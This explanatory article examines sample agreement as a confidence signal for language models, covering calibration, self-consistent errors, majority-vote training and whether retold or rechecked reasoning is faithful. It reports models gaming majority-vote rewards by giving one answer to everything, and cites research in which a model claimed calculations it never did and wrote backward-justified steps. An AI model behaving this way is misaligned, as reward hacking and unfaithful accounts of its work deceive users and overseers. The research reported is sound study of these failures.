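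The audit has several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding later reran part of the comparison with fixed versions and one prompt, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, at the same accuracy. A few answer keys may be wrong, which would make some correct answers look like confident errors. Ding also chose the main statistical comparisons after seeing earlier results.

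The 48% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models or questions. GPQA-Diamond's questions are hard, and GPT-4.1 had to answer them directly. Ding tested no reasoning models in the main study, and current models get far more of these questions right. Agreement can separate right from wrong answers well on one set of questions and barely at all on another, as the contrast with the results of Zollo and colleagues shows.

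### Low agreement as a warning

Low agreement supports a firmer conclusion than high agreement does. If the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples, at least 60% of the samples are wrong, whichever answer is right. The agreement rate is an upper limit on the share of samples that are right, but it sets no lower limit, because samples that all agree may all be right or all be wrong.

Low agreement shows that a single answer to the question would have been unreliable, which is a good reason to look further. It doesn't prove that the leading answer is wrong, because the right answer can win with a small share of the votes, as it often did in Bay and Yearick's logs.

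Low agreement can also be a reliable warning of error and still miss most errors. In Ding's data, flagging every GPQA-Diamond answer with less than 80% agreement would have caught about 61% of the errors by mini with a chain of thought, but only 29% of those by GPT-4.1.

### Setting a threshold

The same agreement rate can go with different levels of accuracy, so anyone using it as a confidence score has to measure how the two relate for their own model and questions. They need a set of questions typical of the real work, with answers established without the model. They then draw a fixed number of samples for each question, with their usual prompt and settings, and plot accuracy against agreement. Too few samples make the scale coarse. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, points out that with three extra samples, support for an answer can take only four values: none, a third,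 two thirds or all.

Suppose a firm labels 200 of its questions, draws ten samples for each and gets these results:

| Samples that agree | Questions | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 5 (6%) |
| 8 or 9 | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| 6 or 7 | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| 5 or fewer | 30 | 20 (67%) |

If the firm accepts only unanimous answers, it can automate 45% of the questions with an error rate of about 6%. If it accepts answers with at least eight matching samples, it can automate 70% with an error rate of 10%. The better threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a manual check. The firm may find that no threshold is strict enough. With five errors in 90 unanimous answers, the true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 12%, so a firm that can tolerate only 1% needs many more labelled questions or another kind of check.

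The best-scoring of many thresholds will look better than it is, because some of its success will be luck. Lyu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the threshold on one set of questions and measuring its performance on another. The questions used to choose the threshold also have to resemble those the system will be used on. Zollo and colleagues used agreement to recalibrate a score based on token probabilities. The recalibrated score had an expected calibration error of 0.045 on mathematics problems like those they had fitted it to, and 0.140 when they fitted it on one mathematics dataset and tested it on another.

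Agreement can be measured without labelled answers. Zollo and colleagues developed a method that learns to predict agreement from pairs of answers and then needs only one answer per question in use. Its average calibration error was 0.083, compared with 0.268 for the model's stated confidence. Training the same kind of predictor on correct answers instead reduced the error to 0.051. Without labels, the predictor can only learn how likely the model is to repeat itself, and Zollo and colleagues warn that it will inherit any confident errors.

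The firm also has to decide what to do with answers below the threshold. Another sample from the same model may not help. In one of Sethi's tests on a small model, a score based on agreement separated good from bad results almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. But replacing low-scoring answers with new samples changed no outcome and took more than four times as many model calls. A bigger model doesn't always help either. When Ding simulated sending low-agreement questions from smaller models to GPT-4.1, accuracy reached at most 36%, while using mini for every question gave 40%.

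A threshold has to be measured again whenever the model changes, because calibration depends on how the model was trained. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered briefly. They argue that prediction training encourages this, because a model that puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right 60% of the time can predict the text better by lowering that probability. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant has other goals, and they found that it disrupted the calibration.

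They found that chain-of-thought answers were often miscalibrated too, but Lyu and colleagues and Ding got better scores with a chain of thought. Switching reasoning on or off therefore also requires a new measurement. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), when one model assigned its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

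Upgrading a model can make an old agreement threshold less reliable even if accuracy hardly changes. On Ding's questions, 62% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers met a threshold of 80%, and 36% of those were wrong. With GPT-4.1, 77% of answers met the same threshold, and 48% of those were wrong.

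## Why the same wrong answer comes back

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer that returns on every sample a self-consistent error. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

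Requiring all 15 samples to match is a strict test, because a model that gives a wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. The result also depends on the temperature. Suppose an answer depends on one token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. All 15 samples are then wrong 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 are wrong 83% of the time. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the same error look more consistent.

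Tan and colleagues counted scattered errors, which vary between repeated outputs, and self-consistent errors, which recur, in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. For example, if scattered errors fell from 30 to 10 per hundred questions while self-consistent errors stayed at 5, the self-consistent share of all errors would rise from one in seven to one in three. Repetition can then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, though unanimous answers needn't become less reliable, since a larger model also gives more unanimous right answers.

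Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary, separated right answers from scattered errors well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC for the same model and dataset was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Across four models and both datasets, the AUROC on these errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

That drop follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy close to zero, so no right answer can score better. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, they tie with the errors, while the other 10% look less reliable. The AUROC is then 0.45. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse, which is more informative. When Tan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether its own SciQ answers were true, the AUROC was 0.76 on scattered errors and 0.63 on self-consistent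 ones. For a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, it fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors therefore resemble right answers in more than their consistency.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

None of those models was a reasoning model. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions, drawn from five benchmarks, eight times in each mode. With four other models added for comparison, the experiment produced 74,944 samples.

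Althoubi measured how often wrong answers match with a collision index, the chance that two wrong samples of the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If a question has n wrong samples, and a particular wrong answer a appears nₐ times among them, then

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose that eight samples of the jacket problem give the right price of £75 twice, £80 four times, and £60 and £70 once each. There are six wrong samples, and only the £80s match, so the index is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong samples were £80, and 0 if they were all different.

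The table shows the average index for each model and benchmark. AMC is a school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
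| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. However, the index can be calculated only for questions with at least two wrong samples, and reasoning left fewer of these. On MATH-500, the smaller model had 117 such questions with reasoning off and 25 with it on, and the 25 were probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by about as much as before. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that they all point in the same direction. They also all come from two closely related models.

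Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match, which makes them harder to outvote, but it also made wrong majorities rarer. With reasoning off, fewer than half of the eight samples were right on an average of 36.9% of questions. With reasoning on, the average was 13.6%. The spread of wrong answers can affect the vote only when fewer than half of the samples are right, because an answer with more than half of the votes wins anyway.

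The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that single samples made, both for the four models or modes with reasoning and for the four without. Voting added only 1.1 points of accuracy with reasoning, compared with 3.5 without, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove.

Agreement became a slightly worse confidence score when reasoning was on. Across the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. The answers were more accurate with reasoning, so turning reasoning on can improve the answers while making agreement a weaker guide to which ones are right.

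Giving more weight to confident samples did not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by more than chance could explain. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. If six samples give a wrong answer and two give the right one, the two need more than three times the average weight of the six to win. Confidence scores were seldom that much higher for the correct samples. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples.

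### A stable preference and a remainder

Wrong answers could agree simply because the model prefers one of them on that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement such a preference explains. They worked with runs, each a batch of 32 or 50 samples of one question. For every run with a wrong majority, they did the following:

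1. They used the question's other runs to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each of the wrong ones.
2. They simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated runs in which a wrong answer won.
3. They compared the average agreement rate in the simulated runs with the rate in the real ones.

If the real wrong majorities average 70% agreement and the simulated ones average 63%, a stable preference reproduces 90% of the agreement (63/70).

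For five open models, the preference reproduced all of the agreement on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME, as expected when a model answers the same prompt in separate calls. The ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.06, and Zhang and colleagues traced the excess above 1.00 to noise in the estimated preferences. For three GPT-4.1 models, whose answers came from Ding's audit, the preference reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond but only 59 to 78% on AIME.

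GPT-4.1's samples need not share a further source of error, because Ding's participants each wrote their own prompts, while the open models all answered under one fixed set-up. Suppose one person's prompt leads the model to answer 12 nearly every time, and another's leads it to answer 15. Each run then has nearly perfect agreement, but a simulation based on a mixture of the two would show only about 50%. The different prompts would produce this gap even if every sample were independent.

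Some of the results support this. When Zhang and colleagues let the simulated preferences vary from run to run, the simulated runs agreed more than the real AIME runs did. GPT-4.1 mini without a chain of thought also has the largest remainder on each benchmark. It had nearly seven runs per question, compared with about two and a half for the others, so its estimates probably mixed the most prompts. Zhang and colleagues state that their data cannot separate the model's effect from the set-up's. Running GPT-4.1 many times with one fixed prompt would be a direct way to separate them.

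### Where the preference comes from

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data and from biases from later training, but they tested neither possibility.

Misconceptions in the training text would explain why larger models make as many of these errors as small ones, because more capacity doesn't help if the text is wrong. They should also lead different models to the same mistakes, since developers train on much of the same public text. But Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This counts against shared misconceptions as the main cause, at least on trivia and school science. It doesn't rule them out, because the Llama model is five times as large and may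 have learned more of the answers.

On multiple-choice tests, the wrong options are a likely cause. If a model picked at random among three wrong options, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, wrong answers from Althoubi's models matched 61 to 77% of the time. With nine wrong options, random picks would match 11% of the time, but on MMLU-Pro they matched 59 to 77% of the time. A model clearly picks some wrong options much more often than others, which is what test writers intend.

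Ding shuffled the answer options and found that an option's position can make a model more likely to choose it. But a general preference for one letter doesn't fully explain the agreement. When Zhang and colleagues simulated votes using a model's average preference across a whole benchmark, the votes agreed far less than when they used a separate preference for each question.

Two wrong answers to the same AIME problem matched 10 to 26% of the time, even though AIME has no answer options to choose from, so attractive options can't be the whole explanation. The most likely reason is that some mistakes in the working are easier to make than others. In the jacket problem, adding back the £20 is an easy mistake to make, and it always leads to £80.

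Training may also narrow the range of answers a model gives. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Althoubi reports that Saha and colleagues (2026) found this kind of training reduced the variety of ways a model continued its reasoning, although they looked only at correct solutions. Althoubi's own experiment can't show what training contributes, because both modes of a Qwen3 model come from the same training. A more direct test is to train a model to give answers that agree and see what happens to its errors.

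### Training on the majority answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on benchmark questions whose answers they withheld from it. The model produced 64 samples for each question, and the training program treated the most common answer as correct, so samples with that answer received a reward of 1 and the others received 0. The program then adjusted the model's weights to make the rewarded samples more likely, and the updated model produced the next batch. The table gives single-sample accuracy before and after training.

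| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Some of these gains are larger than voting could have produced. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that before training, a vote among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After training, a single sample was right 83.4% of the time. The model must therefore have learned to solve some problems on which its majority answer had been wrong.

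This is puzzling, because on any one question the reward can only strengthen the answer that is already most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, such training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. If the wrong answer wins every vote, its share rises to 67%, 80% and then 89%, while the right answer's share falls to 9%. Someone tracking only the agreement rate would wrongly think the model was improving.

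Zuo and colleagues argue that even when the majority answer is wrong, most reward decisions are correct if the other errors are scattered. Suppose ten samples of the jacket problem give £80 twice, £75 once and seven other prices once each. The program wrongly rewards the two £80s and wrongly withholds a reward from the £75, but it correctly withholds one from the other seven. If £80 had appeared eight times, most of the decisions would have been wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial majority answers were right, but 92% of the reward decisions were. Even with scattered errors, a wrong majority means that only wrong answers are rewarded, so this argument alone doesn't explain why the model learned the right answers.

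Wilson and colleagues found a better explanation in how training combines questions. Each update in their main experiment summed the changes from 256 questions, and at such batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Errors specific to one question push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, while correct rewards push in a common direction and add up.

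Wilson and colleagues tested how reward errors affect training by corrupting the true rewards in two ways. When they reversed about 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the same direction as with true rewards. When they reversed the same share according to response length, so that the errors had something in common, the cosine between the update and the true direction was only 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). With about 30% of rewards reversed by length, the update pointed slightly against the true direction. They therefore expect training on majority answers to work poorly where many questions share a misconception, but they did not test this case.

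In one training run, a small Qwen model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training updates on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would have changed. Training on other problems can therefore sometimes correct a model's preference for a wrong answer.

The same run also narrowed the range of the model's answers, which makes agreement between them less informative. On the full MATH-500 benchmark, training on majority answers raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points, nearly as much as training on the true answers did (26.2 points). But the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. The model mostly learned to give in one try the answer it would previously have reached by vote.

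On the training questions, the average agreement rate was 9 points higher than accuracy at the start of training and 15 points higher by the end. When training rewarded matching the true answers, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. This is direct evidence that training can make a model's errors more consistent, although it comes from short runs of one small model.

### When agreement keeps rising and accuracy collapses

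Longer training can destroy the link between agreement and accuracy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before this training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

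When the model was trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply as the agreement rate jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. If a model gives the same answer to everything, its outputs always agree, so it earns the highest possible reward. Training on an easier set for more than two passes ended in a similar collapse.

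*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model after 846 updates. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Every sample agreed, and the vote counted only final answers, so every sample earned the full reward. A person who read the working would have noticed the problem at once.

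Other experiments suggest that this was not limited to one set-up. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), all three Qwen models eventually declined sharply under majority-vote training on the MATH problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the same pattern of early success and later collapse, and reports that small training sets prevent it.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model's sampled answers came to agree on nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once all the samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to adjust. With thousands of new problems, the model always has more disagreement to remove, and it can do so by giving the same answer to every problem.

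They delayed or prevented the collapse in several ways. Training on the easiest third of DAPO kept the model improving over three passes, even when they picked the easy problems only by how often the model's answers agreed. Using fixed majority answers, which the original model produced before training, also made training more stable and led to similar accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed answers became much less useful as training went on, although they were nearly as accurate as new ones.

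Another approach is to trust close votes less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, made training more cautious on questions where the samples disagreed, and matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 tests. This reduces the harm from wrong majorities that arose by chance. It can't help with self-consistent errors, which have the highest agreement and so look the most trustworthy. Wang and colleagues conclude that these errors generally can't be identified without outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets such information by checking answers with a tool, which can stop a common wrong answer from gaining votes in each round.

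The simplest safeguard was to stop training when accuracy peaked. Shafayat and colleagues found the peak by setting aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and scoring the model on them against the true answers during training. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point. They could not have used the agreement rate to decide when to stop, because it was still rising when accuracy began to fall.

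## Asking the model to retell or recheck its steps

Someone who doubts an answer often asks the model to go through its reasoning again instead of asking for a new answer. The model then writes new text with its earlier working and answer still in its context. It doesn't replay the computation that produced the answer. If the retold steps match the original ones, the model may simply have copied them.

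A model that remembered how it had reached an answer should notice if someone altered its written reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this on four open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They warned the models that their chains of thought might have been altered, then asked whether they had been. Half had been, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, most results were not clearly better than guessing, even when the experimenters had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.

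The models also did about as well with another model's reasoning as with their own, which suggests that they judged their own reasoning as any reader of the text would. When Napa and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step into MMLU-Pro reasoning and asked where it was, the models found it 42.5 to 89.5% of the time. They almost never identified where a step had been reworded or removed. The leading commercial models might do better, but they can't be tested this way because their developers don't let users supply an altered chain of thought.

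### How a model adds 36 and 59

A retelling can also differ from what happened inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. They built an approximate copy of the network from parts that are easier to interpret, and mapped how those parts influenced each other and the answer.

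The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the total, using the approximation that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same parallel calculations. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by having its weights adjusted until it predicted the right numbers.

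The explanation supports the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is wrong about how the model reached that answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes less harmless cases from the same research. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the user gave a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A model that retells its steps always has such a hint, because its earlier answer is in the context.

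On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. These are selected examples from one model, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These examples show that a retelling can misdescribe the computation, but not how often it does.

### Limited access to earlier states

A model keeps intermediate results for each token it processes and can use them when it writes later tokens, so it has some access to its earlier processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could report on such internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

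At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected that a concept had been injected and named it in about 20% of trials. It did this before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

In another experiment, closer to a retelling, Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the reply, it more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as the text.

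This qualifies the claim that a model only rereads its old words, but it doesn't much help someone who wants an accurate account of a solution. Noticing one strongly injected concept is much easier than listing the steps of a calculation in order. When the model accepted "bread" as its own choice, it also made up a reason for choosing it. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and that the simplest explanation for the successes is a set of narrow mechanisms, each suited to one kind of report. So a retold solution may contain accurate details about the computation, but the user can't tell which ones.

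### Opposite answers with similar reasoning

People often feel reassured when a model gives the same reasons twice. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined how much a model's reasons change when its answer does. The experiment tested eight models, counting versions with reasoning on and off separately, on 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer.

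The main comparison used two prompts with questions on little-known subjects. In one prompt, the user cited the document after the model had answered. In the other, the user told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and gave the correct answer under the other.

Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning, then scored how similar the two texts in each pair were, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, and pairs with the same answer averaged 0.817. Pairs about two different questions averaged 0.140.

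One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document described as a politician. Under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then wrote under one prompt that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, but rejected the claim under the other. Most of the text was biographical information about Seki that was the same whichever answer the model gave.

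Matching reasons are weak evidence because they are almost as common when the answers conflict. If the similarity scores are roughly bell-shaped, the reported difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60 for telling same-answer pairs from opposite-answer pairs, where 0.5 is chance. The separation is weak partly because the similarity measure mostly reflects a text's topic and can miss a single decisive sentence. But a measure based on shared word sequences gave only a slightly larger difference.

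GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning was clearly less similar when its answers conflicted, by 0.132 on the same scale. It stated definite facts, such as a place of birth, when the user cited a document, but said it had no knowledge of the subject when told to use only what it knew. The GPT-4o result is based on 12 pairs. Some of the other models had fewer, so the study can't rule out smaller effects in those models.

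The experiment didn't include mathematics, where the steps constrain the answer more tightly. Even in mathematics, two solutions can share most of their steps and reach different answers. In the jacket problem, the right and wrong solutions differ only in the last line. If all the steps match, including the last, the answers will match too, but any mistake in one solution will also be in the other.

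### How often a recheck changes the answer

When rechecking its steps, unlike when retelling them, the model is supposed to look for mistakes. Reasoning models do this without being asked. They often reach an answer partway through the chain of thought, then go over the problem again before they finish. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this rechecking in eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, using 3,427 chains of thought from each model.

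Another model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the next one in the same chain of reasoning. In over 90% of cases, the recheck left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of rechecks turned a wrong answer into a right one.

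The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is, because many of the first answers were already right. A fairer measure is the number of wrong answers that rechecking corrects, minus the number of right answers it spoils, as a share of all wrong first answers. The table shows this share for five of the models, calculated from their average accuracy on the benchmarks.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in errors |
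|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

Across all eight models, rechecking added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy and used about 17 to 48% of the tokens. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell by 3.8 points and it generated 30% fewer tokens. The rechecks still left more than four fifths of the errors uncorrected.

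The models didn't concentrate their rechecks where they were most needed. Magistral-Small stated an answer about nine times per problem on MATH-500, where it was nearly always right, and about four times on the harder AIME. So a long series of confirmations may mean only that the problem was easy.

When a model rechecks an answer and confirms it, this adds little confidence if the model usually confirms its wrong answers too. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and on a recheck it confirms 98% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, a confirmed answer is then right 81% of the time.

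Training models on examples of successful corrections didn't make them better at correcting their own answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on sets of solutions, varying the share that contained a wrong answer and a later correction from none to all. Whatever the share, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4 to 6% of the time. Training on solutions with more rechecks raised accuracy, but almost entirely by improving the first answer.

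These rechecks happened inside a single chain of thought, with no user involved. A follow-up message such as "check your steps" also leaves the old answer in view, but it adds social pressure that can make a model abandon a right answer, so the percentages may differ when a user asks for the recheck.

### Later results

Later work finds somewhat more corrections when it counts intermediate steps as well as final answers. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the rechecks in chains of thought from models of the same generation. About 85 to 95% only confirmed an earlier result, so roughly 5 to 15% found a mistake. Skipping the kinds of recheck that had rarely found mistakes cut token use by up to 20% and left accuracy about the same.

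Whether a model actually reasons when it rechecks an answer may depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity partway through the chain of thought. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the classifiers could often identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. The models wrote much of their reasoning on those questions after they had in effect settled on an answer.

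On GPQA-Diamond, the classifiers' accuracy rose gradually as the reasoning progressed, which suggests that the reasoning contributed to the answer. The text changed course almost only in responses where the predicted answer also shifted sharply, though Boppana and colleagues got mixed results on whether the change in the text and the shift in the prediction happened at the same point. Still, a chain of thought that reverses a wrong step is better evidence of real checking than one that repeats "yes, that's correct".

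None of these experiments measured unaided rechecks in the leading models of late 2026, which may correct themselves more often. *DecompGym* (2026) had newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, design algorithms, but a judge explained to them why an attempt had failed. In 119 cases where the first attempt failed, a retry that used the judge's explanation succeeded 94 times, and a new attempt without it succeeded 67 times.

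The retries with an explanation also included the failed program, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. The benefit varied between models. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of 81 problems with the explanations and 61 without them, while GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with them and 76 without.

### When a retelling is useful

A retelling is useful when someone or something other than the model will check the steps. If the model answers only "£80" for the jacket, the user has no steps to check, but the written working lets the user find the wrong step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is not a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, but they still recommend it for communication and for letting experts verify the work.

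If a model's steps start from the right facts, each step is valid and the last one gives the answer, then the answer is right, whether or not the steps describe what happened inside the network. A user checking the answer therefore needs to ask for every quantity, formula and source, not a summary. They can then check the arithmetic with a calculator and look up the sources, but they also have to check that the steps address the question asked.

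An error in the steps is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove the answer is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a solution in which a model gave the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length of 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. The reader has to check whether the answer depends on the error.

Retelling is much less useful for finding out why a model chose an answer. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues discuss, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Two older models often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. A reader could have found faults in those reasons, but could not have learned the real cause from them. Changing the order of the options and asking again would have been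 a better test.

Some steps are too specialized for the user to check and can't be given to a calculator. The user can still have the model work out these steps again, as long as it can't see the original results.

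## Having each step derived again without sight of the original

A long solution has many steps, and a user who wants to test all of them needs a routine for hiding each result in turn. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, describe one that uses only the original model. For each step, a program sends the model four separate requests, none of which includes the earlier replies except where stated:

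1. **State the goal.** The model sees the question and the solution up to and including the step, and describes in one sentence what the step does, without copying it.
2. **Collect what the step depends on.** The model picks out the earlier steps and the parts of the question that the step directly follows from.
3. **Derive the step again.** The model sees the goal and the collected information, but not the original step, and works towards the goal.
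4. **Compare.** The model sees both versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

In one of their examples, a solution correctly reached the equation 6x = x² + y² but then rewrote it as a circle of radius 3/2. Given only that equation and the goal of completing the square, the model found a radius of 3. The comparison therefore flagged the original step, which would have made the circle's area a quarter of its true size.

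### From step verdicts to a score

If the new versions contradict c steps and are unrelated to u steps, the solution's score is

score = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(c + 0.3u))

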